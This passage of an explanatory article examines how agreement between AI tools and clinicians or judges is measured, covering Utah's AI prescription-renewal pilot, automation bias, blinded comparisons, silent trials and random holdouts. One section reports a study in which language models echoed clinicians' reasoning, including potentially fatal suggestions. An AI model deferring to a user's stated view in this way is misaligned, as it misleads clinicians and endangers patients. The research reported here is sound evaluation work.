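| **Both doctors see it first** | 67% | 75% |

By this measure, the coin now looks more reliable than a colleague. The coin matches the colleague at a switch rate of about 27 per cent, slightly below the 29 per cent average inferred from Berger and colleagues' data for a range of tasks. Utah's physicians could read the patients' answers and would surely notice if the AI were guessing. The example shows only that equal rates are not evidence of quality when everyone has seen the AI's answer.

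A fair comparison would need pairs of physicians who judged the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's decisions. Researchers could then compare how often each physician agreed with the AI and with the other physician. Even then, the standard would be only as good as the physicians' decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. An AI that agrees with hurried clinicians as often as they agree with each other may have met only a low standard.

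### Mistakes that nobody rechecks

The same memorandum describes how a physician and the AI could make the same mistake on a renewal. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full medical record may also show things patients don't always mention, for example that their kidneys are failing, that a hospital recently stopped the drug although the old prescription still looks active, or that they have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since starting an antidepressant.

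The reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If an important fact was missing from that information, a careful physician with no automation bias could approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. A second physician who read the same file would probably approve it too. Some of the first physicians noticed that information was missing and asked for more, and these are the cases the pilot counted as disagreements and sent for a second opinion.

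The state points to several protections. The list of about 190 drugs leaves out injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and outside clinicians helped remove some riskier ones before the launch. The memorandum also argues that many ordinary renewals rely on equally thin records, and that patients who can't get a renewal may be harmed by going without their medicine. These points give reason to think that serious shared mistakes are uncommon, but they don't show how many there are.

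Utah's safety analysis has the same gap as its agreement score. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, with ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements, but a renewal that both the AI and the physician wrongly approved would not have received one. The office also reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. That is limited evidence about shared mistakes, because harm from an outdated prescription can take months to appear, and both the patient and the company may fail to connect it with the renewal.

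### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It promised that the pilot would not move to phase two without consistent evidence of safety, and it invited the board to examine the data with officials, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

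In the reply, the physicians' review serves as both a safeguard and a measurement. It is a valuable safeguard even if the AI influences the physicians, because patients don't receive the bad renewals that physicians stop. But it is a much less reliable measurement, because the AI's influence raises the score that may justify reducing the review. If a physician stops half of the AI's mistakes, the other half will be recorded as successes.

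In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, told the board that concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish" that the tool is safe to use independently. It warned of automation bias and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals, as well as whether it reaches the same result as a clinician. The College also regarded the 9 per cent of renewals that physicians had not approved at first as a reason to keep physicians involved, although the second review had turned most of these into agreements.

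The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that supervision could turn into "rubber-stamp approval" where staff are under pressure to work quickly. It asked medical boards to require records of when clinicians override an AI. Such records would be useful, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate.

Doctronic and the state would respond differently to the escalations that physicians called overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. State officials welcome caution in a new system and "aren't rushing" to reduce it, according to the state's data sheet. If Doctronic changes the system, the phase-one results will describe an older version. According to TechTarget's summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, by the Stanford health-law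 scholar Michelle Mello (2026), raises a similar concern that vendors may make large changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The state had formed a working group with the licensing board and started an independent review, because the published results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state's slides also mention stronger requirements for access to medical records and the removal of one drug from the list.

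The slides describe the independent review as "third-party validation of reported data". If the reviewers only check that Doctronic counted correctly, they may confirm that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, but they won't learn how many of those renewals were right. To learn that, they would have to reassess a sample of the approved renewals.

Utah is extending the approach. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that in October the state added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The expansion also brings in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical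 pilots, outside evaluators*). First prescriptions have less protection than renewals against a mistake that the physician and AI share, because no earlier clinician has judged the drug suitable for the patient.

### Rechecking the agreements too

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, and K Health, which supplies the AI for its online visits, used a better design in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). They examined 461 visits in which the AI interviewed the patient and recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision. The physician's decision agreed with the AI's recommendation in 56.8 per cent of visits.

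Expert physicians then rated the quality of the AI's recommendations and the physicians' decisions. They reviewed every visit in which the two differed, as in discrepant analysis, but also a sample of the visits in which the two agreed. The researchers gave each sampled agreement extra weight to represent the agreements the experts had not reviewed.

This can correct the error in the worked example. After the doctor sees the advice, there are 84 agreements, and 12 of them are wrong. Suppose the specialist rechecks all 16 disagreements and a random quarter of the agreements (21 cases). On average, three of the 21 will be wrong. Each rechecked agreement represents four, so the estimate is 12 wrong agreements and 72 right ones. Adding the 8 disagreements in which the AI was right gives 80 correct answers out of 100, which is the AI's real accuracy. The calculation works even though the doctor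 saw the advice, because it uses the specialist's judgment of the AI's answers and doesn't count every agreement as correct.

In the Cedars-Sinai study, the experts rated 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the physicians' decisions. Anyone who treated agreement as accuracy would have concluded that the AI was right little more than half the time. The agreement rate probably made the AI look worse than it was, whereas in Utah it may make the AI look better than it is.

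Nobody knows whether the physicians in the study had viewed the AI's recommendations before deciding. If many had, the 56.8 per cent overstates blind agreement, and the 67 per cent describes physicians who had the AI's help. This wouldn't affect the rating of the AI's own recommendations, but the experts who gave that rating knew which recommendations came from the AI. Experts impressed by AI could have rated them too generously, and sceptics too strictly. The researchers can't tell from the ratings how large this effect was or which way it went.

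### What sound adjudication requires

Adjudicators should review the disagreements and a random sample of agreements, shuffled together so that they can't tell which cases were disputed. They should reach their own answer before seeing the AI's or the first reviewer's, and then rate both without knowing which came from the AI. Reading the AI's recommendation first can influence them just as it influenced the first reviewer. Preventing this in Utah would mean removing the recommendation from the file and, where the wording of the interview reveals it, replacing the interview with a plain summary of the patient's answers.

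They also need information that the AI and the first reviewer lacked. For prescription renewals, this could include the full medical record, a recent blood test, or what happened to the patient in the following months. Reviewers who see only the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same things. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable, but it can reveal a missed condition that no reviewer could have known about from the interview.

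The adjudicators should be independent of the company, and at least two should judge each case separately so that researchers can measure how often they disagree. The rule for settling their disagreements must treat approvals and rejections alike. Utah's rule didn't, because one physician's approval was enough to confirm a renewal, while a rejection required both physicians. Researchers should also publish the original agreement rate next to the adjudicated accuracy, so that readers can see how much the second review changed the score.

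The sample of agreements has to be large enough to find uncommon mistakes. If 5 per cent of the approved renewals are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the sample needs about 300 renewals for the same chance. Phase one of Utah's pilot would produce about 164 approved renewals if each of its 250 patients made one request and the five-month rates held. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, perfect adjudicators who rechecked all 164 would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding no mistakes.

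## What does a blinded comparison measure?

In a *blinded comparison*, the person decides without seeing the AI's output, and the AI runs without access to the person's decision. Blind agreement, G₀, is how often the output and the decision match.

Researchers have three main ways to measure it:

| Design | Blind agreement | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **People answer, then see the advice** | Comes from the first answers | Comes from the revisions, which may be rarer than switches in normal use |
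| **The AI runs silently beside normal work** | Comes from real decisions | Not measured |
| **The same people read cases with and without AI, weeks apart** | Comes from the unaided readings | Comes from the changes between readings, some of which are ordinary inconsistency |

### Answering before the advice appears

In the first design, the software shows the case but not the AI's output. The person enters a decision, and the software saves it. The software then shows the AI's recommendation, and the person keeps or changes the decision. The log holds both decisions for each case, and comparing them gives the switch rate s and the resistance rate r.

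The software also has to hide indirect signs of the AI's rating. If the AI puts suspicious scans at the top of the queue, a radiologist can guess how it rated a scan before opening it.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this design on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked the same 40 dog x-rays for 33 findings. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding, and the software marked scores of at least 60 per cent with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the x-ray. The other eight first entered provisional answers, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

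| | Advice shown with the x-ray | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that matched the AI** | 91% | 89% |
| **Flagged findings that radiologists reported as present** | 71% | 65% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |

The reference standard was a vote among 10 to 13 other radiologists, so the accuracy figures cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the vote is most reliable. Seeing the AI's advice early made radiologists slightly more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 91 per cent of the time with early advice and 90 per cent with late advice, while the AI alone was right 94 per cent of the time.

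A two-point difference in agreement is not necessarily trivial, because the AI flagged only 11 per cent of the findings and so most matches were cases where neither the radiologist nor the AI marked the finding as present. A radiologist who left every answer at the form's default of "no" would have matched the AI 89 per cent of the time. The gap on flagged findings is more informative, though with so few radiologists it is not firmly established (one-sided p = 0.07).

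The cut-off for the red triangle provides stronger evidence. An AI score of 59 per cent means nearly the same as one of 61, but only the second produces a triangle. Radiologists who saw the advice early reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the advice, the jump was 15 points. They seldom revised their answers, so most of their jump must reflect differences in the x-rays themselves. We can attribute the difference between the two groups' jumps, about 13 points, to showing the triangle early.

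The early advice had the most influence on minor findings. Radiologists reported 76 per cent of flagged non-critical findings when they saw the advice early and 65 per cent when they answered first. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating. But the result fits with the radiologists' own reports that the AI helped mostly with incidental findings.

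Asking radiologists for a first answer didn't measurably slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of a minute. Answering first more clearly lowered their opinion of the tool. Radiologists who answered first called the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, against 36 per cent in the other group, and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, against 4.2. If a hospital adopts this design permanently, its staff may come to resent the second step.

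### People stick to what they have entered

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, 65 to the AI's answer and five away from it. Their blind agreement with the AI was therefore about 88.4 per cent, roughly half a percentage point below their final agreement. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5 per cent of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it.

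We can use this to estimate what happened in the other group, which never gave an unaided answer. If its blind agreement would also have been 88.4 per cent, a final score of 91 implies a switch rate of about 22 per cent:

(91 − 88.4) / (100 − 88.4) ≈ 0.22

This figure is rough, because rounding alone could put it anywhere from 14 to 30 per cent and the two small groups may have differed to begin with. Still, it suggests the same AI had several times as much influence when its advice appeared at the start. A hospital that measures s by asking staff for first answers, but shows them the advice immediately in everyday use, could badly underestimate how much the AI influences them. The estimate of G₀ doesn't have this problem, because people have no earlier answer to stick to when they give their first.

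Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and they cite psychological research on why people dislike reversing a decision. Not everyone is so reluctant. In Ryan and colleagues' study, physicians also recorded a first view, and two thirds of those who had decided against treatment switched when the AI recommended it. But they had one patient to consider, while each radiologist had 1,320 findings to review. Earlier experiments with laypeople also had mixed results. In one, people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was wrong. In another, the order made no detectable difference.

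People who know that advice is coming may also put less thought into their first answer. Suppose the doctor in the earlier worked example, who is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone, is right only 70 per cent of the time on first answers. Blind agreement with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time then falls from 68 to 62 per cent. An evaluator would underestimate how often doctors working alone agree with the AI, and would credit the advice with too much of the final score.

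It is hard to tell whether the veterinary radiologists did this. Their final accuracy was close to that of the other group, which counts against serious carelessness. But radiologists in both groups left about three quarters of their probability estimates at the default of 0 per cent, and nobody can tell whether they did so out of certainty or haste. One safeguard is to withhold the advice altogether in some randomly chosen cases, so that any first answer might be the final one.

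### Running the AI silently

A hospital can avoid both problems by not showing the advice to anyone. The AI runs on the hospital's live records and produces a recommendation for each patient at the point when it would in real use. The software stores these recommendations where staff can't see them, and staff treat patients as usual. Evaluators later compare the AI's recommendations with the staff's decisions or with what happened to the patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call this a "silent trial" and list other names, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation".

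A silent trial estimates blind agreement for the hospital's own staff and patients under ordinary time pressure. It also reveals technical faults that a test on old records can miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. It reports the model's *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

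If clinicians had seen the broken model's predictions, its fault might not have shown up in the agreement rate. In the earlier example, the coin matched doctors' decisions 75 per cent of the time when they saw the result of the flip before deciding.

Hiding an AI's predictions from staff also stops the predictions from changing the outcomes they are compared with. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted how long children would stay, for 1,052 admissions over six months, and hid the predictions from clinicians. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned the discharge for day five and so made the prediction correct. Acting on other kinds of prediction can make them look wrong. If an AI warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff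 prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this effect made a successful model appear to get worse.

A silent trial can't measure the switch rate, because staff don't see the AI's advice. For the same reason, it can't directly show whether an AI would reduce pathologists' workload or reporting time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* leaves such questions to a later study in which staff do see the output.

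Hiding the AI's advice may also fail to remove its influence on the staff. Some may consult a chatbot built on the same model. If the hospital has used the AI openly for a year and then hides it for a month, doctors may have learned to decide as it does. The AI would then have helped to shape their decisions that month, even though they saw no recommendations.

Few silent trials, in which hospitals run a model with its output hidden, have been published. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of medical AI after development, screened 628 records and kept 18. They describe only three silent trials, one of them the kidney study. The search left out vendors' documents and preprints, so hospitals surely run more of these trials than it found. But prospective evidence of any kind is uncommon. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization,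 Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5 per cent of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States to a registered prospective trial.

In a 2026 review of the existing trials, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers use inconsistent terms and report different things. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials focused on measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist yet, but McCradden leads a project, CANAIRI, that is drafting some. For an agreement rate, guidelines should at least require researchers to report what staff could see, when the AI produced its output, and what information the AI used.

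### Reading the same cases twice

In a reader study, clinicians read the same set of past cases once with AI and once without. A *washout period*, usually of some weeks, separates the two readings so that the clinicians forget their first answers. In a well-planned study, half of them start with the AI and half without, so that the effect of practice on the cases isn't mistaken for help from the AI. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study all worked without the AI first, so the results can't separate the two effects.

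The unaided readings give G₀. The second reading is also closer to how people respond when the advice is there from the start, because nobody has just committed to an answer. As with the pathologists' estimates, though, some of the changes are ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a doctor matches the AI in 68 of 100 cases and would change 10 answers between two unaided readings. If agreement stays at 68, five changes are towards the AI and five are away from it. Even if the advice had no influence, researchers would then calculate a switch rate of 16 per cent (5 out of 32) and a resistance rate of 7 per cent (5 out of 68). The overall change in agreement, zero, would still be right. To correct the two rates, researchers need a further unaided reading to measure how often answers change without advice.

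Researchers also often choose harder cases for reader studies than those seen in everyday work, so that a small number of readings will reveal a difference. Fogliato and colleagues did not run a washout study, but they also used past cases, and they deliberately favoured x-rays on which earlier radiologists had disagreed. Blind agreement on such a set will usually be lower than in a clinic.

Readers may also have less information than they would with a real patient. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better on average when they had the patient's clinical history. A study that leaves out the history therefore compares the AI with doctors who are performing worse than usual, and some of the measured agreement may disappear when they have the history.

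### When the AI knows what the clinician thinks

The human can also influence the AI. A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into a chatbot and asks for its opinion may get the same diagnosis back. If the hospital counts this as agreement, it is partly scoring the AI on repeating what the doctor told it.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight language models. The versions differed mainly in how much reasoning they did before answering. The researchers first gave each model the case alone and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They then gave it the same case with an expert clinician's reasoning and told it to do its own analysis.

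| At least three items in common with the clinician's list | Model had the case alone | Model also had the clinician's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible diagnoses** | 65.8% of runs | 93.5% of runs |
| **Next steps** | 20.3% of runs | 53.8% of runs |

The left-hand column shows the blinded figure. More than half of the final overlap on next steps appeared only after the model had received the clinician's list.

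The expert's reasoning always contained the right diagnosis, and models that saw it included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of this gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying. When they supplied misleading reasoning that left out the right diagnosis, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 models. For GPT-4o, an older model, the drop was 29.8 points. Reviewers judged some of the clinician's suggestions potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of these in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

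These differences are so large that a hospital would have to test the specific model it uses, and newer models may behave differently. In the three models where researchers tried it, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy. This makes the advice safer, but the comparison still isn't blind because the model sees the clinician's opinion.

For models that tend to conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" routine, in which the clinician asks for the AI's list before sharing any thoughts. This keeps the clinician from influencing the AI's answer, but the clinician still sees that answer before giving their own. For a blinded comparison, both have to answer separately, and the software should store both answers before revealing either.

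Even blinding isn't enough if the clinician's opinion is already in the patient's record. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied a widely used model from Epic, which supplies electronic health records. Every 20 minutes, the model updates a patient's risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

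The researchers used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, and sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. They scored the model three times, each time cutting off its predictions at an earlier point:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Until the patient left hospital** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Until the patient met the definition of sepsis** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
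| **Until a clinician first ordered a relevant test or treatment** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row stops before the sepsis officially begins, but in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before that point, so it is not a fair test of prediction. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. In the bottom row, where the clinicians had not yet acted, the model did no better than chance.

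An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about the patient, so no longer picking up signs of clinicians' suspicions explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference suggests that Epic's model relied on what clinicians had done, though much of the decline would have happened anyway. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits in different workflows. The Michigan results come from one hospital and don't rule that out.

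Hiding the risk score from clinicians would not have prevented this leak, because the information was passing from the clinicians to the AI. An ordinary silent trial could therefore find high agreement between a sepsis model and doctors when the model was only detecting that the doctors had started treatment. To prevent this, evaluators can use the AI's last output before the clinician's first relevant order, or remove orders and clinicians' notes from its inputs. Removing them makes the test harsher, since a deployed AI would normally have them.

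### Combining separate answers

An organisation can use blind answers to make decisions as well as to score the AI. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets to test a procedure called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people, pairing people who had worked without advice. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and 4.45 on average. It was still more accurate than showing advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51 per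 cent of the time.

Part of the gain comes from extra labour. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised people decided alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the procedure would beat an advised person who could also call in a colleague. The tiebreakers were also simulated, and a real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed.

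The reason for the gain appears when the switch rates given earlier are set beside the tiebreakers' answers:

| The first person and the AI disagree | Advised person adopts the AI's answer | Separate tiebreaker gives the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (21% of all cases)** | 34% | 71% |
| **AI is wrong (13% of all cases)** | 20% | 53% |

People who had already formed an opinion revised it too little when the AI was right. Tiebreakers had no opinion to defend, so they gave the AI's correct answers twice as often. But they also gave the AI's wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Automation bias can't explain these errors, because the tiebreakers hadn't seen the AI's answers. These cases probably mislead both people and machines.

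The same figures show how often a blind match is a shared mistake. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was right in 77 and wrong in 23. People disagreed with it in 13 of those 23, so in about 10 the person and the AI independently gave the same wrong answer. They matched in about 66 cases overall, so roughly one blind match in seven was a shared mistake.

An organisation that scored its AI against the procedure's final decisions would also repeat the flaw in discrepant analysis. The AI would get credit for all 66 matches and for the 22 or so disputes in which the tiebreaker agreed with it. It would score about 88 per cent, 11 points above its real accuracy, even though nobody had seen its advice. The blind figure of 66 per cent is a sound measure of how often people and the AI separately reach the same answer. To find out how often that answer is right, the organisation needs evidence that comes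 from neither, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

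## What is learned by withholding the advice at random?

Once staff see an AI's advice on every case, the hospital can no longer observe what they would have decided without it. A *holdout* preserves some of that evidence by hiding the AI's recommendation in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent, chosen at random as they arrive. The AI still runs on those cases, and the software stores its answer for later comparison with the staff's decisions.

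The agreement rate in the cases without advice estimates blind agreement, G₀. The rate in the other cases is the ordinary score, G₁, and the difference between the two is the effect of the advice. Because the advice is withheld at random, both groups should have similar patients, doctors and workloads. If doctors chose which cases went without advice, they might pick the easy ones, where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

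A holdout can run for as long as the AI is in use, so the hospital can repeat the measurement after an update or a change of staff. It also doesn't require anyone to revise an answer they have just entered. But the software must show when it is withholding advice, so that nobody mistakes an empty screen for an all-clear.

### How many cases to hold out

The number of held-out cases depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know G₀. For a margin of error d at 95 per cent confidence, it needs

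n = 1.96² × G₀(1 − G₀) / d²

If blind agreement is about 70 per cent and the hospital wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900 cases. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would require four times as many. The number of cases needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so a hospital that makes 18,000 relevant decisions a year would have to withhold advice in 5 per cent of them, and one that makes 180,000 in 0.5 per cent.

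The effect of the advice is a difference between two estimates, so it is less certain than either. Suppose the first hospital finds 70 per cent agreement in its 900 held-out cases and 76 per cent in the other 17,100. The estimated effect is 6 points, give or take about 3. Almost all of that margin comes from the held-out cases, because the advised group is so large. In a smaller project with 900 cases in each group, the margin would be about 4 points.

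The switch rate is harder to estimate precisely because it concerns only the 30 per cent of cases in which people would have disagreed with the advice. If nobody moves away from the advice after seeing it, the hospital's figures imply a switch rate of 20 per cent, plus or minus about 8 points. A hospital that wants separate figures for recommendations to treat and to wait needs a large enough holdout for each.

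### A judge with and without the algorithm

The bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, made such a comparison by withholding advice in about half of the cases, many more than a routine holdout would. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash with the court or can go free on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

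Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose team includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, analysed 1,891 first arrests. Their counts also make it possible to separate the two kinds of recommendation:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge matched the algorithm, all cases** | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| **Judge matched it when it recommended a signature bond** | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| **Judge matched it when it recommended cash bail** | 43.3% | 51.6% |
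| **Judge required cash bail, all cases** | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In the last row, the judge required cash bail about equally often with and without the recommendation. The recommendations seem to have led the judge to switch some people to cash bail and about as many away from it, so a court that tracked only the total would have missed the algorithm's influence.

Even with almost 1,900 cases, the size of the influence is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in agreement is about 2 to 10 points. Even assuming the judge never moved away from the advice, the switch rate of 19 per cent calculated earlier could be from about 6 to 30 per cent.

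The experiment was *single-blind*, meaning that the arrested people didn't know whether the judge had received a recommendation, though the judge did. This mattered because the researchers also wanted to study what people did after the hearing. If a judge told someone that an algorithm had predicted they would miss their court date, the remark might change whether they turned up. Keeping people unaware ensures that the recommendation can affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

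### Outcomes that the court never sees

To test whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers had to define a mistake. They counted a signature bond as wrong if the person later missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as wrong if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, because nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

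Random assignment solves part of the problem. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of those people either received one, and the court saw them behave well, or received unnecessary cash bail. Suppose that 60 in 100 people received a signature bond and behaved well when the judge decided alone, but only 58 in 100 did when the judge saw the recommendation. Unnecessary cash bail must then have risen by 2 in 100. The researchers still can't tell whether it rose from 10 to 12 in 100 or from 20 to 22, but the change is enough to compare the two ways of deciding.

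With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's error rate for any of the three risks. The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. No group in the experiment had its bail set by the algorithm alone, so the researchers calculated a range for its performance. They assumed first the best and then the worst about people who received cash bail from the judge although the algorithm recommended a signature bond. The algorithm did worse than the judge across that range. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

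The advice made the judge agree more often with an algorithm that was less accurate than the judge, so a court would have been wrong to treat the higher agreement as a sign of quality. The judge's accuracy apparently didn't suffer, perhaps because helpful and harmful changes cancelled out.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one judge in one county. The researchers used interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and they present the results mainly as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a mistake also ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. The comparison with the algorithm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as one missed date.

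### When the advice changes what happens to the patient

Advice can contaminate outcomes as well as decisions, as in the earlier case of a warning that looked like a false alarm because staff acted on it. The two effects can distort an AI's score in opposite directions. Suppose an AI warns that a pregnant woman is likely to develop pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high-blood-pressure condition. Her doctor prescribes aspirin, which lowers the risk, and she stays healthy. The warning may have caused both the prescription, which makes the AI look right, and her good health, which makes it look wrong.

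If the doctor decides before seeing the warning, the warning can't influence that decision. But if the doctor then sees the warning and prescribes aspirin, the outcome is still contaminated. Withholding the warning altogether prevents it from influencing either the decision or the outcome.

Contaminated outcomes cause the most trouble when developers update a risk score. Scores become less accurate as populations and treatments change, so developers refit them to recent patients. But many of those patients received extra care because the old score was high. The new score then rates similar patients as low risk, and doctors who trust it may stop giving the care that kept the earlier patients safe.

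Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show that repeated refitting doesn't necessarily fix this. For example, a patient's risk might be 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. A refitted score might settle at 30 per cent. Doctors would respond with milder treatment, which would make the patient's risk 30 per cent. The score would then look perfectly accurate, even though it caused the patient to receive too little care.

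The remedy is to refit the score only on a random holdout of patients whose doctors never saw the score. The developers can't replace this holdout with patients who were scored but not treated, because doctors usually had a reason not to treat them, such as a low score.

The holdout should be neither too small nor too large. If N is the number of patients and n the number held out, the total cost is

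k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, counted for example in cases of disease, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient with a score fitted to n held-out patients. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but makes the score better for everyone else. At the best size, the harm of holding out one more patient equals the total benefit to the others. If the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large.

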